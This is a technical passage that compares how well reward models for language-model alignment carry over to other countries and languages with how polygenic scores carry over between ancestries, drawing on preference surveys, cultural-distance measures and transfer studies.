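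Allele frequency corresponds to how much the candidate responses vary in each feature. If every response in the training data is equally polite, a model can't learn that politeness matters. If people care equally about accuracy and politeness, and this model is then applied to responses that vary equally in both, it will explain only half of the variance in people's stable preferences. Movva and colleagues make a related distinction between the preferences a dataset can measure and those that annotators express in it.

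Low variation in the test data can also hide disagreement. In the example with weights of 2 and 1, suppose that the variance of politeness is only a tenth that of accuracy. The effect correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.92, even though the weights stay the same. A test built from uniformly polite responses would make a reward model look more portable than it is.

| Term in genetics | Counterpart in a reward model | How it could reduce accuracy abroad |
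|---|---|---|
| Effect correlation | Agreement in weights | People there care more about politeness and less about accuracy |
| Ratio of heritabilities | Ratio of label reliabilities | Annotators there make more slips |
| Linkage | Proxy features | Citations go with correct answers less often in the local language |
| Allele frequency | Variation among candidate responses | Local responses differ in politeness, but the training responses did not |

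The four terms are not fully independent. When the responses being compared differ more, people have clearer preferences between them and the labels become more reliable. Label reliability therefore depends on the set of comparisons as well as on the annotators, much as heritability depends on the population.

The reward model version of the formula assumes that the features' contributions add up, that everyone in a population shares the same weights, and that the noise is unrelated to the features. It also assumes that the model has learned the home population's weights exactly, which no real model does. In the genetic simulations, samples of between 100,000 and 300,000 people gave the same relative accuracy, because smaller samples reduced accuracy by the same proportion in every population. That may not be true of a reward model trained on a few dozen annotators.

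If annotators in every population judge the same responses, the responses vary equally across populations, and proxy features correlate equally strongly with their causes. Any difference in accuracy must then come from differences in weights or label reliability.

### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

The arcsine formula links pairwise accuracy to the correlation r between s and t. A geometric argument shows why it works.

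Scale s and t so that each has a variance of 1, and assume that they follow a joint bell curve. Then t can be written as

t = r × s + √(1 − r²) × n

where n follows a bell curve and is independent of s. Plot s on the horizontal axis and n on the vertical axis. The points form a round cloud, with equal density in every direction from the centre. The line s = 0 separates the pairs in which the model favours the first response from those in which it favours the second. The line t = 0 does the same for the person. The angle between the two lines is arccos(r).

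The model and the person disagree in the two wedges between the lines. Together, these wedges take up a share of arccos(r)/π of the circle. The pairwise accuracy is the rest:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Solving for r gives

r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

The curve has to be centred on zero, which is always possible because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. The bell shape is a stronger assumption, and it may not fit well when a dataset mixes obvious choices with near-ties. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a slightly different distribution for the noise, but the shape is close enough that this should matter little.

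### Different tastes or noisier choices?

If a reward model has learned the home population's stable preferences perfectly and the label reliability is 0.5, the correlation r is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 75%, the highest any reward model could reach on these labels.

The same model can then be tested abroad on the same pairs. If label reliability is still 0.5 but the effect correlation is 0.8, r² falls from 0.5 to 0.32 and accuracy falls to 69.1%. Identical tastes with a label reliability of 0.32 give the same r² and accuracy. In both cases, the model loses 36% of the variance it explained at home.

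The remedy depends on why accuracy fell. If tastes differ, a chatbot trained with this reward model will give people abroad responses they like less than others it could have given. If the labels are only noisier, the model already ranks responses correctly for them, and better instructions for annotators might close the gap. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart using pairwise accuracy, however many pairs they collect.

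Repeat judgments can. Show people the same pair twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their answer. The correlation between the two judgments equals the label reliability, so the share of pairs on which they agree with themselves is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(reliability)/π

People repeat their choice 66.7% of the time when the reliability is 0.5 and 60.4% of the time when it is 0.32. About a thousand repeated pairs in each country would usually be enough to detect this difference, if the judgments are independent. Dividing r² by the reliability then gives the squared correlation between the model's scores and people's stable preferences, which is 0.32/0.5 = 0.64 if tastes differ and 0.32/0.32 = 1 if only the noise differs.

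Repeat judgments by the same person still don't measure disagreement within a population. Two people in the same country may each be consistent but want different things. An ordinary reward model gives everyone the same prediction, so it can no more predict these personal tastes than it can predict noise. Measuring them requires several annotators per prompt. Suppose that shared taste accounts for 40% of the variation in recorded preferences, stable personal taste for 20% and noise for 40%. People would then agree with themselves on 70.5% of pairs but with each other on only 63.1%. The best possible reward model would reach 71.8% accuracy, because it can predict only the shared part.

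Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed with each other at a similar rate, about 63%. If both groups shared the same taste and were equally noisy, the accuracy ceiling for any reward model on such comparisons would be about 72%. The sample was small, so the ceiling could plausibly be from 67% to 76%. A reward model with 70% accuracy abroad could therefore be far from the local ceiling or very near it.

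Researchers can also compare weights directly by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each population's choices between the same pairs, using a list of readable features. Noise shrinks all the estimated weights by about the same factor, while different tastes change their proportions. In the example, home weights of 2 and 1 would become about 1.4 and 0.7 if reliability fell to 0.32, but might become 1 and 2 if tastes differed. This comparison works only if the list includes the features that people care about.

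### Accuracy for one person and for one comparison

The formula of Wang, Guo and colleagues applies to whole populations. Ding and colleagues used a different equation for their estimates of accuracy for a single person. Their starting point is how much the training data reduce uncertainty about the person's genetic value, the part of the trait that the variants determine:

individual accuracy = 1 − (uncertainty after training / uncertainty before training)

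Both uncertainties are variances. Before training, every variant's effect is unknown, and the equation assumes that all effects come from the same bell curve with variance σ_β². After training, effects are well known for combinations of variants in which the training sample varied a lot, and poorly known for other combinations. The full equation is

rᵢ² = 1 − k × Σⱼ [(xᵢ·eⱼ)² / (k + λⱼ)] / (xᵢ·xᵢ)

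Here xᵢ lists the person's variants, measured relative to the training average. Each eⱼ is a direction in which people's DNA can vary, and λⱼ is the amount of variation along that direction in the training data. λⱼ grows with the number of participants. The constant k is the variance of the non-genetic noise divided by σ_β².

The equation is easier to read as a weighted average:

rᵢ² = Σⱼ shareⱼ × λⱼ / (λⱼ + k)

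where shareⱼ is the part of the person's squared distance from the training average that lies along direction j. Let k be 100, and suppose that the training data vary by 900 along one direction and by 25 along another. Someone who differs from the average only in the well-covered direction has an expected accuracy of 900/1,000, or 90%. For someone who differs only in the other, it is 25/125, or 20%. With an even mix of the two, it is 55%. People far from the training sample tend to differ from it in directions that the sample hardly covers, so accuracy declines with genetic distance.

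Apart from the common bell curve, the equation assumes that

- effects add up and are the same in everyone, whatever their ancestry;
- every variant has some effect;
- the noise follows a bell curve with the same variance for everyone;
- the variants in the data capture all of the trait's heritability.

Ding and colleagues checked their approach on simulated traits for which many variants had no effect, using a statistical program in place of the exact equation. For each person they calculated a range that should contain the true genetic value 90% of the time. It did so 89.7% of the time for the tenth of people closest to the training sample and 82.4% of the time for the most distant tenth. The ranges were 1.8 times as wide for the distant group, but still somewhat too narrow. The simulations gave each variant the same effect in everyone, which may not be true of real traits.

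Reward models have a close counterpart. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, includes a Bayesian linear model. A language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, z, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights start out uncertain, with a bell curve of variance 1/λ for each. Training on comparisons narrows them down, and the remaining uncertainty about a response's reward is

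u = √(z·H⁻¹z)

The matrix H sums the feature differences between the two responses in every training comparison, plus λ for the initial assumption. The exact version gives more weight to comparisons where the model rates the two responses as almost equally likely to be preferred, but RewardUQ omits this weighting to save computation.

Only the gap between two scores affects a choice, so the natural step is to replace z with d, the difference in features between the two responses. The share of the initial uncertainty that training has removed is then

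accuracy for a comparison = Σⱼ shareⱼ × μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ)

where μⱼ is how much the training comparisons varied along direction j. This has the same form as the equation for polygenic scores, with a comparison in place of a person. If thousands of training pairs differed in length but few differed in their attitude to religion, the model will be sure about which length people prefer and unsure about religion. Its uncertainty grows as a comparison moves away from the kinds it was trained on.

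The reward version assumes that

- the language model's features capture what people care about, and training does not change them;
- preferences are a weighted sum of these features;
- all annotators share the same weights and follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- a bell curve is a good approximation to the uncertainty that remains after training.

*RewardUQ* shows that the approach is practical. The researchers trained several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The Bayesian linear model did best in most settings. It worked much better on features from a language model trained to judge responses than on features from a general-purpose one, so the assumption about features matters in practice.

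Related methods also use similarity to the training data. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses the inputs to a reward model's last layer to check whether a new prompt and response resemble the training examples. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a model that predicts a range of rewards instead of a single number. This model detected both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar responses better than earlier methods.

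None of these uncertainty measures accounts for who is choosing, so the accuracy they imply is an upper limit, as with the genetic equation. Developers can use them to detect prompts and responses unlike those in the training data, but to detect people whose tastes differ from those of the annotator pool, they need data on what people in different countries prefer.

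## Surveys: how far preferences differ between and within countries

The largest survey of this kind is one Zhang and colleagues ran before building the Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample resembled the country's adult population in age, gender, education and region.

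### The same prompts in five countries

Participants saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a question about productivity hacks, and picked the best of four short responses to each. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, wrote all four. One was its default response. For the other three, the researchers asked Llama for answers that reflected different values, then selected one from each end of a value scale and a balanced one. Professional translators translated the English originals into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi and half in English.

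Most prompts used one of two value scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, which has measured people's beliefs around the world since 1981. The first scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. If a user mentions a loss, for instance, a traditional response might draw on the user's faith, while a secular one might say healing takes time.

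Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 according to its place on the scale, then averaged each person's scores. The distributions were similar in all five countries, with most people near the balanced middle but many well away from it in each direction. For everyday prompts, the two scales explained much of the variation within countries but hardly any between them.

Disagreement within a country limits the accuracy of any ordinary reward model, but if Indians disagree with each other as much as Americans do, it does not change the model's accuracy on Indians relative to Americans. Portability falls when the tastes that Americans share differ from those that Indians share. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that a reward model trained on Americans would make few errors about Indians beyond those it already makes about Americans.

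However, some of the variation within countries is probably noise. Each participant saw about seven prompts per scale. The main analysis excludes choices of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so a typical American's score on a scale is based on about three choices. If people picked at random among the remaining responses, their scores would also have a single peak in the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. Repeat judgments from the same people would show how much of the spread is stable taste. The country averages are much more reliable, because random errors cancel out over thousands of people.

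The clearest difference between countries is in the choices that the main analysis leaves out. Indian respondents chose the default response only 35% of the time, compared with 61% for Americans. Picking at random from the four responses would give 25%.

This gap has several possible explanations. The default responses mostly leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which may appeal less to Indians. The translated responses may also have been less polished. Or Indian participants may have chosen less carefully, which would pull their share towards 25% even if their tastes were the same as Americans'. Comparing Indians who read the responses in English with those who read them in Hindi would help distinguish these explanations, although those who prefer English probably also differ in education and region.

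Zhang and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, in a range that covers only 41% of the people surveyed. This figure comes from the main analysis, which excludes the default responses, so it probably understates how many people are content with what language models usually write.

### Free conversations in PRISM

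In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let 1,500 people from 75 countries choose their own topics, whereas surveys with fixed prompts ask people to judge answers to questions they did not ask. In late 2023, participants held up to six conversations with language models from a set of 21. Two were about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

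PRISM is less broad than its number of countries suggests. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that the US and the UK supplied over 40% of the participants and that more than 65% were white. Kirk and colleagues set quotas for 33 other countries to balance the regions, but they recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required English. English-speaking online workers in Nigeria or Thailand may well be closer to Americans in outlook than most of their compatriots are. If so, PRISM understates the differences between countries.

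PRISM found some regional differences in how participants ranked 21 models. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa, and palm-2 ranked four places lower in the US. Part of this may be chance, because fewer than 900 participants came from outside the US and the UK, and when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, almost any of the top ten models could come first.

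Rankings also changed with the topic. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and worse in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. People in different regions raise different topics. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than participants anywhere else. A model can therefore rank lower in a region because of what people ask there, even if their tastes are the same as elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation, but topics still varied within each type.

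Some participants happened to ask the same question; for example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still disagreed about the answers, so differences in topic cannot explain all of the disagreement. But the groups were too small to compare countries, so this shows only differences between individuals.

Americans disagreed widely among themselves. The model they chose most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited other Americans less well than those picked by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for Americans who are not white, a loss that a national average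 would have hidden.

PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so its data can't be used to separate personal disagreement from disagreement between countries. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for 2,582 of its prompts, and in DICES, an older dataset, several people rated the safety of each conversation.

### Whose norms, and who is judging

Everyday prompts and open conversation may miss the situations where culture matters most, such as etiquette. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US about 63 scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a guest at an Indian dinner wants to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate.

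The country where the scenario took place predicted the answers best, ahead of the participant's own country. This helps portability because the prompt is part of a reward model's input. If the prompt mentions that the dinner is in India, the model can learn to apply Indian norms. It will have more trouble when the prompt doesn't mention the country, as a question about dinner with the neighbours might not.

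Participants agreed with each other least when they judged scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with psychological research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others. Developers should therefore be careful about treating agreement as a sign of quality. American annotators might agree about Indian etiquette because they share a simple idea of it, while Indian annotators disagree because they know the exceptions.

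The wording of the question also made some difference. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to put personal preference first when asked about their own behaviour than when asked what was appropriate. Respondents in the US and South Africa showed the opposite pattern. These gaps were modest and, with about 40 people per country, uncertain. Still, annotators asked to pick the most appropriate response may choose differently from annotators asked to pick the one they like, and the effect may vary by country.

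A study of storytelling also found little difference between countries. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages and had three people per story and language write down the moral. They used language models to measure how similar the morals were in meaning. For the same story, morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Morals in the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The measure is crude, and two morals can use similar words to recommend different things. But the gap would probably be larger if readers in each country had drawn distinct lessons.

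### Measuring cultural distance

To plot a reward model's accuracy against cultural distance, researchers first need a way to measure that distance. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed one from population genetics. The fixation index, or F_ST, measures how much of the variation in a set of people lies between groups:

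F_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

In genetics, H_T is the chance that two alleles at the same place in the genome differ when they come from the whole population, and H_g is the same chance when they come from one group. Muthukrishna and colleagues treated each survey question as a place in the genome and each answer as an allele.

Suppose two countries have equal populations, and a third of the people in one and two thirds in the other answer yes to a question. Overall, half of the people say yes, so two random people give different answers with a probability of 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.5. For two people from the same country, the probability is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.444. The index is (0.5 − 0.444)/0.5, or 0.11, which means that 11% of the variation lies between the countries and 89% within them. The index would be 0 if both countries had the same share of yes answers, and 1 if everyone in one country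 said yes and everyone in the other said no.

Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the distance between two countries by combining the index over many questions in the World Values Survey, which 170,247 people in 80 countries answered between 2005 and 2014. They merged answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" because people in some countries are more inclined to choose the ends of a scale than people in others. The distances from the US include 0.026 for Canada, 0.046 for Great Britain, 0.115 for Japan, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt. No country was further than 0.3 from either the US or China, so most of the variation in values lies within countries.

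Predictions can carry over poorly even when the fixation index between two populations is low. The genetic index between Hong Kong and Great Britain is only about 0.04, yet polygenic scores trained on British people lose about half their accuracy in people of Chinese ancestry. The cultural and genetic indices are not directly comparable, because the cultural one depends on which questions the survey includes.

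The same formula also applies to the choices in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The last column below compares each country with the US, counting each choice as either the default response or not.

| Country | Cultural distance from the US | Share choosing the default response | Fixation index for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 61% | 0 |
| Italy | 0.061 | 53% | 0.007 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 45% | 0.026 |
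| France | 0.079 | 51% | 0.010 |
| India | 0.093 | 35% | 0.068 |

The default response was less popular in countries culturally further from the US, as expected if preferences between responses follow cultural distance. The exception was Brazil and France, which were in the wrong order. But with only five countries, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and the Americans were also the only group in which everyone read the English originals.

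Two countries can be about equally far from the US and even farther from each other. Sweden and Colombia are 0.115 and 0.102 from the US, but 0.261 from each other. A reward model trained on Americans' preferences could lose the same amount of accuracy in both countries for opposite reasons, and a correction that helps in one could do harm in the other.

National averages also hide regional differences. The average index between regions is 0.01 in the US, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India. On average, Indian regions differ more from each other than India as a whole differs from the US. Some regional samples had little more than 100 people, so these figures are rough. Even so, annotators recruited in one Indian city may not represent the whole country.

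Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the scale does not depend much on the exact questions. Distances from the US calculated from a random half of the questions correlated at 0.95 with the original distances. Genetic distance was a poor substitute, with a correlation of only about 0.2. The original data are getting old, but *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* updates the distances from the US with answers from the survey's 2017 wave.

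Even a perfect measure of the distance between populations is not enough to predict how much accuracy a reward model loses. Suppose that 60% of people at home and 40% abroad prefer response a, which gives an index of 0.04. A model that has learned the home majority's choice is right 60% of the time at home and 40% abroad, which is worse than guessing. If the shares are 95% and 82%, the index is again about 0.04, but the model is still right 82% of the time abroad. Portability depends on how often the majority preference changes between populations, so it should be worst for prompts on which people at home are already divided.

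### How small differences reveal a person's country

It is easy to guess where someone lives from their values, even if most variation lies within countries. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to predict people's country from their survey answers, using 100 people each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They did this to check the source material for PLURAL, a dataset of artificial preferences they generated from such answers.

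Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, found the same with pairs of countries. Using up to 189 questions from the World Values Survey, their classifiers distinguished Americans from people in another country with an average accuracy of 95.5%, and at least 89.8% in each of the 59 comparisons. With only ten questions about personal values, accuracy was 73% for the US and Japan, 75% for the US and China, and 82% for Japan and China.

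A person's country is easier to identify from their answers to many questions than from one answer. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to each question, and that a person's answers are independent of each other. One answer identifies the country correctly 60% of the time. Using the majority of a person's answers raises the accuracy to 75% with 11 questions, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101, even though 96% of the variation on each question lies within the countries. Real answers are not independent, so each extra question adds less than in this example. Similarly, most genetic variants differ only modestly in frequency between populations, but a person's ancestry can be identified quite precisely from hundreds of thousands of them together.

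Not all of the differences are small. Whether someone had signed a petition was the most informative question in about half of the comparisons with the US, and belief in God was the most informative in about a third of those with China. Some of a classifier's accuracy may also come from picking up on differences in translation and interviewing methods between countries.

A classifier can accurately tell from survey answers which of the two countries people come from, even if people in both would choose almost the same responses to everyday prompts. The classifier can weight the questions so that every difference between the countries counts in the same direction. A person choosing between two responses weighs many features by how much they care about each. Some of the differences between countries then favour one response and some favour the other, so they partly cancel out.

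Liew and colleagues also used their classifiers' accuracy as a measure of cultural distance. It correlated at 0.76 with the distances from the US that Muthukrishna and colleagues had calculated using the fixation index. But India is among the countries furthest from the US by classification accuracy, and closer than Japan or Sweden by the fixation index. Many tests of reward models include Indian annotators, so the choice of measure could substantially change a plot of reward model accuracy against cultural distance.

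### Stated values are not choices

Value surveys cover topics such as God, abortion and national pride, while chatbot users mostly want help with tasks such as writing an email or planning a trip. Inglehart and Welzel's two scales summarise large differences between countries in survey answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that the same scales did not separate the countries when people chose between everyday chatbot responses. They suspect that the prompts were not political enough. A value survey may therefore be much better at predicting a reward model's errors on questions about religion or family than on travel advice.

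PRISM can be used to compare what people say they want with how they rate responses. Before their conversations, participants rated how important it was for a language model to be factual, fluent, creative and so on. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful responses, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Participants were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. After each conversation, they rated their favourite model on the same qualities and said which ones had influenced their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with their earlier ones.

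Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. A lack of variation among the candidate responses could also contribute. If someone cares most about factual accuracy but all four responses are accurate, something else will decide their choice. Even a perfect survey of what people value would not measure how much the responses differ in those qualities.

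## Transfer tests: reward models scored on other populations' choices

The most direct test of portability is to run a reward model on choices from several countries and count how many it predicts correctly. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest study to this. The study scored two existing reward models on the choices of PRISM participants from seven countries. It then trained each model further (fine-tuning) on one country's choices and scored it again on other people from the same country.

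### Seven countries in PRISM

Oh and colleagues used 85% of each country's participants for training and 15% for testing, so nobody's choices were in both sets. They turned PRISM's slider ratings into pairs by counting the higher-rated response as the chosen one. One reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The other, newer and much larger, belongs to Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

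| Country | Test pairs | OpenAssistant, untuned | OpenAssistant, fine-tuned | Tülu 3, untuned | Tülu 3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 462 | 54.54% | 60.03 ± 0.14% | 63.64% | 63.64 ± 0.66% |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.06% | 61.80 ± 0.31% | 63.35% | 61.45 ± 0.31% |
| New Zealand | 359 | 56.55% | 62.58 ± 1.37% | 61.56% | 65.65 ± 0.98% |
| Australia | 411 | 59.61% | 59.93 ± 0.80% | 66.18% | 65.04 ± 1.34% |
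| Mexico | 122 | 51.64% | 60.93 ± 1.52% | 51.64% | 52.19 ± 0.27% |
| Israel | 284 | 63.03% | 65.96 ± 1.12% | 62.68% | 62.54 ± 1.14% |
| Canada | 346 | 60.40% | 63.58 ± 0.93% | 68.79% | 69.55 ± 0.19% |
| Average | | 58.55% | 62.12% | 62.55% | 62.86% |

The numbers of test pairs are inferred from the percentages; 51.64%, for example, is 63 out of 122.

By the arcsine conversion, the untuned OpenAssistant model explains about 7% of the variance in these participants' preferences, 51% as much as the fine-tuned version, which explains about 14%. The untuned Tülu 3 model explains 95% as much as its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning taught the models only what is distinctive about each country, the older OpenAssistant model would be missing about half of what it could explain, and the newer Tülu 3 model almost nothing. These figures are only an illustration, because fine-tuning teaches other things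 too and the samples are small.

The error bars in the table make the results look more precise than they are. Oh and colleagues trained each fine-tuned model three times, shuffling the training data differently each time, and the ± figures appear to be the spread across those runs. They leave out the error from testing on few choices. For Mexico, that error would be about ±9 points even if all 122 test pairs were independent. The pairs are not independent, because PRISM has only 67 participants living in Mexico, so the test pairs come from about ten people, and a single prompt with four rated answers can yield six pairs.

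The average gain is a little more certain than the gain for any one country. On pairs that the untuned OpenAssistant model got wrong, the fine-tuned model was right 27% of the time. This implies that fine-tuning changed the model's answer from wrong to right on about 11% of all pairs and from right to wrong on about 8%. With about 2,300 test pairs, the average gain of 3.6 points has a margin of error of at least two points. The 51% could therefore be as low as about 35% or as high as about 74%.

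Mexico has by far the largest gain, but only with the OpenAssistant model, which gained nine points from fine-tuning while Tülu 3 gained half a point. Fine-tuning should have helped both models if the Mexican participants shared tastes that the untuned models lacked, and neither if their choices were mostly noise. Chance could account for much of the difference, since nine points amount to 11 pairs, and so could differences in how the researchers trained the two models.

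Mexico did not look unusual in a second test by Oh and colleagues. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion-poll questions with the answers people gave in different countries, and compared the OpenAssistant model's scores for the answer options with the share of people who picked each one. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the untuned model got 84 for Mexico and 82 to 83 for Chile, Australia and Canada. A reward model can evidently match a country's poll answers about as well as it matches other countries' and still do no better than chance at predicting its residents' choices between responses.

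Accuracy also doesn't clearly follow cultural distance. The untuned OpenAssistant model was most accurate in South Africa, and fine-tuning made both models worse there. The ranking for Tülu 3 looks more like what the genetic comparison predicts, with Canada and Australia at the top and Mexico at the bottom, but New Zealand is below Chile. With only seven countries and margins of four to nine points each, these results can't establish whether accuracy follows cultural distance.

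### What the gain from fine-tuning means

Oh and colleagues left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they regard them as representing majority opinion, so there is no home baseline. An accuracy of 58.55% in seven countries could reflect a large loss, or the same model might score no higher on Americans. PRISM has 386 participants living in the US and 340 in the UK, so researchers could calculate a baseline from existing data. It would be imperfect, because both reward models learned from broad mixtures of preference data and not from one country's annotators.

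The nearest substitute is a reward model with seven billion parameters that Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained on 21,474 pairs from 1,113 PRISM participants in all countries. It reached 64.00% accuracy on 278 other participants. A version with half a billion parameters was about three points less accurate, so making the model larger raised accuracy nearly as much as fine-tuning the OpenAssistant model on the right country. The untuned Tülu 3 model, at 62.55%, was close to Raj's result, so a large cultural loss in these seven countries is unlikely, though the two studies tested on different pairs.

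Fine-tuning on PRISM also teaches a reward model features of the dataset itself, such as its short responses. Kirk and colleagues set a 50-word limit, so the responses are much shorter than those many reward models have learned from. Some of the chatbots also malfunctioned, including one that answered a question about slicing a cheesecake and then added stray computer code. A reward model that learns to penalise such answers will do better in both Chile and Canada. This could explain why the older model gained and the newer one did not, since Tülu 3 may already have penalised bad answers.

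The slider is a smaller problem. Some people rate everything highly and others use the whole scale, but these habits cancel out because each pair compares two ratings by the same person. Raj proves that correcting for them leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged as long as higher rewards still go with higher ratings. The slider does, however, produce pairs in which the person hardly had a preference. In one Chilean pair, about why not to cheat in an exam, the two answers scored 94 and 93. Participants never saw the numbers, so a one-point difference may only reflect imprecise placement of the slider.

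The experiment lacks a control in which a model is fine-tuned on an equal amount of another country's data. If fine-tuning on Chilean choices raised accuracy in Mexico as much as fine-tuning on Mexican choices did, the gain would come from PRISM's format or from tastes that Chileans and Mexicans share. If the Mexican data helped more, the difference between the two gains would measure what is specific to Mexico. A second control with American data would show how much of the gain requires foreign annotators.

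PRISM is also almost entirely in English, so Oh and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for people in Chile and Mexico who use chatbots in Spanish, or for Israelis who use them in Hebrew.

### Changing the language but not the culture

Transfer between languages is easier to test because researchers can translate both the training data and the test. For *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 86,000 examples from English preference datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English original, then tested the models on translations of RewardBench. In all four languages, the model trained in English did better on average than the one trained in the language of the test, by about 3 to 4%.

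This result is encouraging for developers who want their reward models to handle Korean, but it isn't evidence about Korean preferences, because every preference in the training and test data came from an English dataset. In the formula's terms, the experiment holds the weights fixed and changes only the form in which the model receives the responses.

Most of the advantage also came from reasoning questions, many of them about programming and mathematics, where answers are right or wrong in any language. Without this category, the average advantage shrinks to about 1.5 points. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained models were 14.0 and 11.1 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained ones for the two starting models that Hong and colleagues used. They think training in English generally works best because it changes the original language model's internal representations the least.

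In the same study, ArmoRM, a reward model released by other researchers, got 90.4% of RewardBench right in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese, even though the preferences were the same in all three languages. Someone who tested this model on Chinese choices and found a 20-point drop might attribute it to a difference in values when much of it came from the language or the translation.

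In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in each language, covering summaries in six languages and chatbot conversations in three. They then used a reward model from one language to improve a system that writes in another. In the best cases, native or advanced speakers preferred the improved system's output to its earlier output more than 70% of the time. Sometimes a reward model from another language worked better than one from the system's own language.

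Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because of proxy features. A Spanish reward model may have learned to reward particular Spanish words, and a Spanish system trained on its scores will learn to overuse them. A German reward model would not have learned to reward those words. If they are right, some errors in a reward model do less damage when it is used in another language than in its own, an effect with no obvious equivalent in polygenic scores. But the researchers assume that a good answer in English is still good in Spanish. That probably holds for summaries, but they concede in a footnote that people may judge differently where culture matters more.

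Other studies of transfer between languages have found everything from strong interference to clear benefits, according to *Themis* (2026), a study of reward models for computer code. *Themis* also reports a pattern that resembles the effect of genetic distance on polygenic scores. Reward models trained on Python did better on programming languages that handle data types similarly, and models trained on Java did better on languages closer to Java. The differences were small, but they show that accuracy can decline with distance even without cultural differences.

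Translated preferences cannot replace local ones. *CAPO* (2025) warns that they often carry over biases from the source language and may not reflect what people prefer. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in language models built for particular regions, which learned the local language but still expressed American values.

### Creative writing in English and Chinese

Benchmarks such as RewardBench mostly test whether a reward model can spot an unsafe, incorrect or unhelpful answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the text people prefer when both are correct, grammatical and of similar length. It has 1,200 pairs of creative texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Trained annotators rated the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of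 three annotators agreed on which text was better.

Four ordinary reward models, which output a single score, averaged 52.7% accuracy across the two languages. One predicted 62.6% of the English choices, but most were near 50%. The average was 52.3% in English and 53.1% in Chinese, so the low accuracy had little to do with either language. These averages are rough because the English results for two of the models are identical in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error, and one of the four was built to grade mathematics.

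Label noise cannot be the main explanation, because generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they pick a response, did much better. The best one scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. By the arcsine conversion, it explained 63% as much variance in Chinese as in English.

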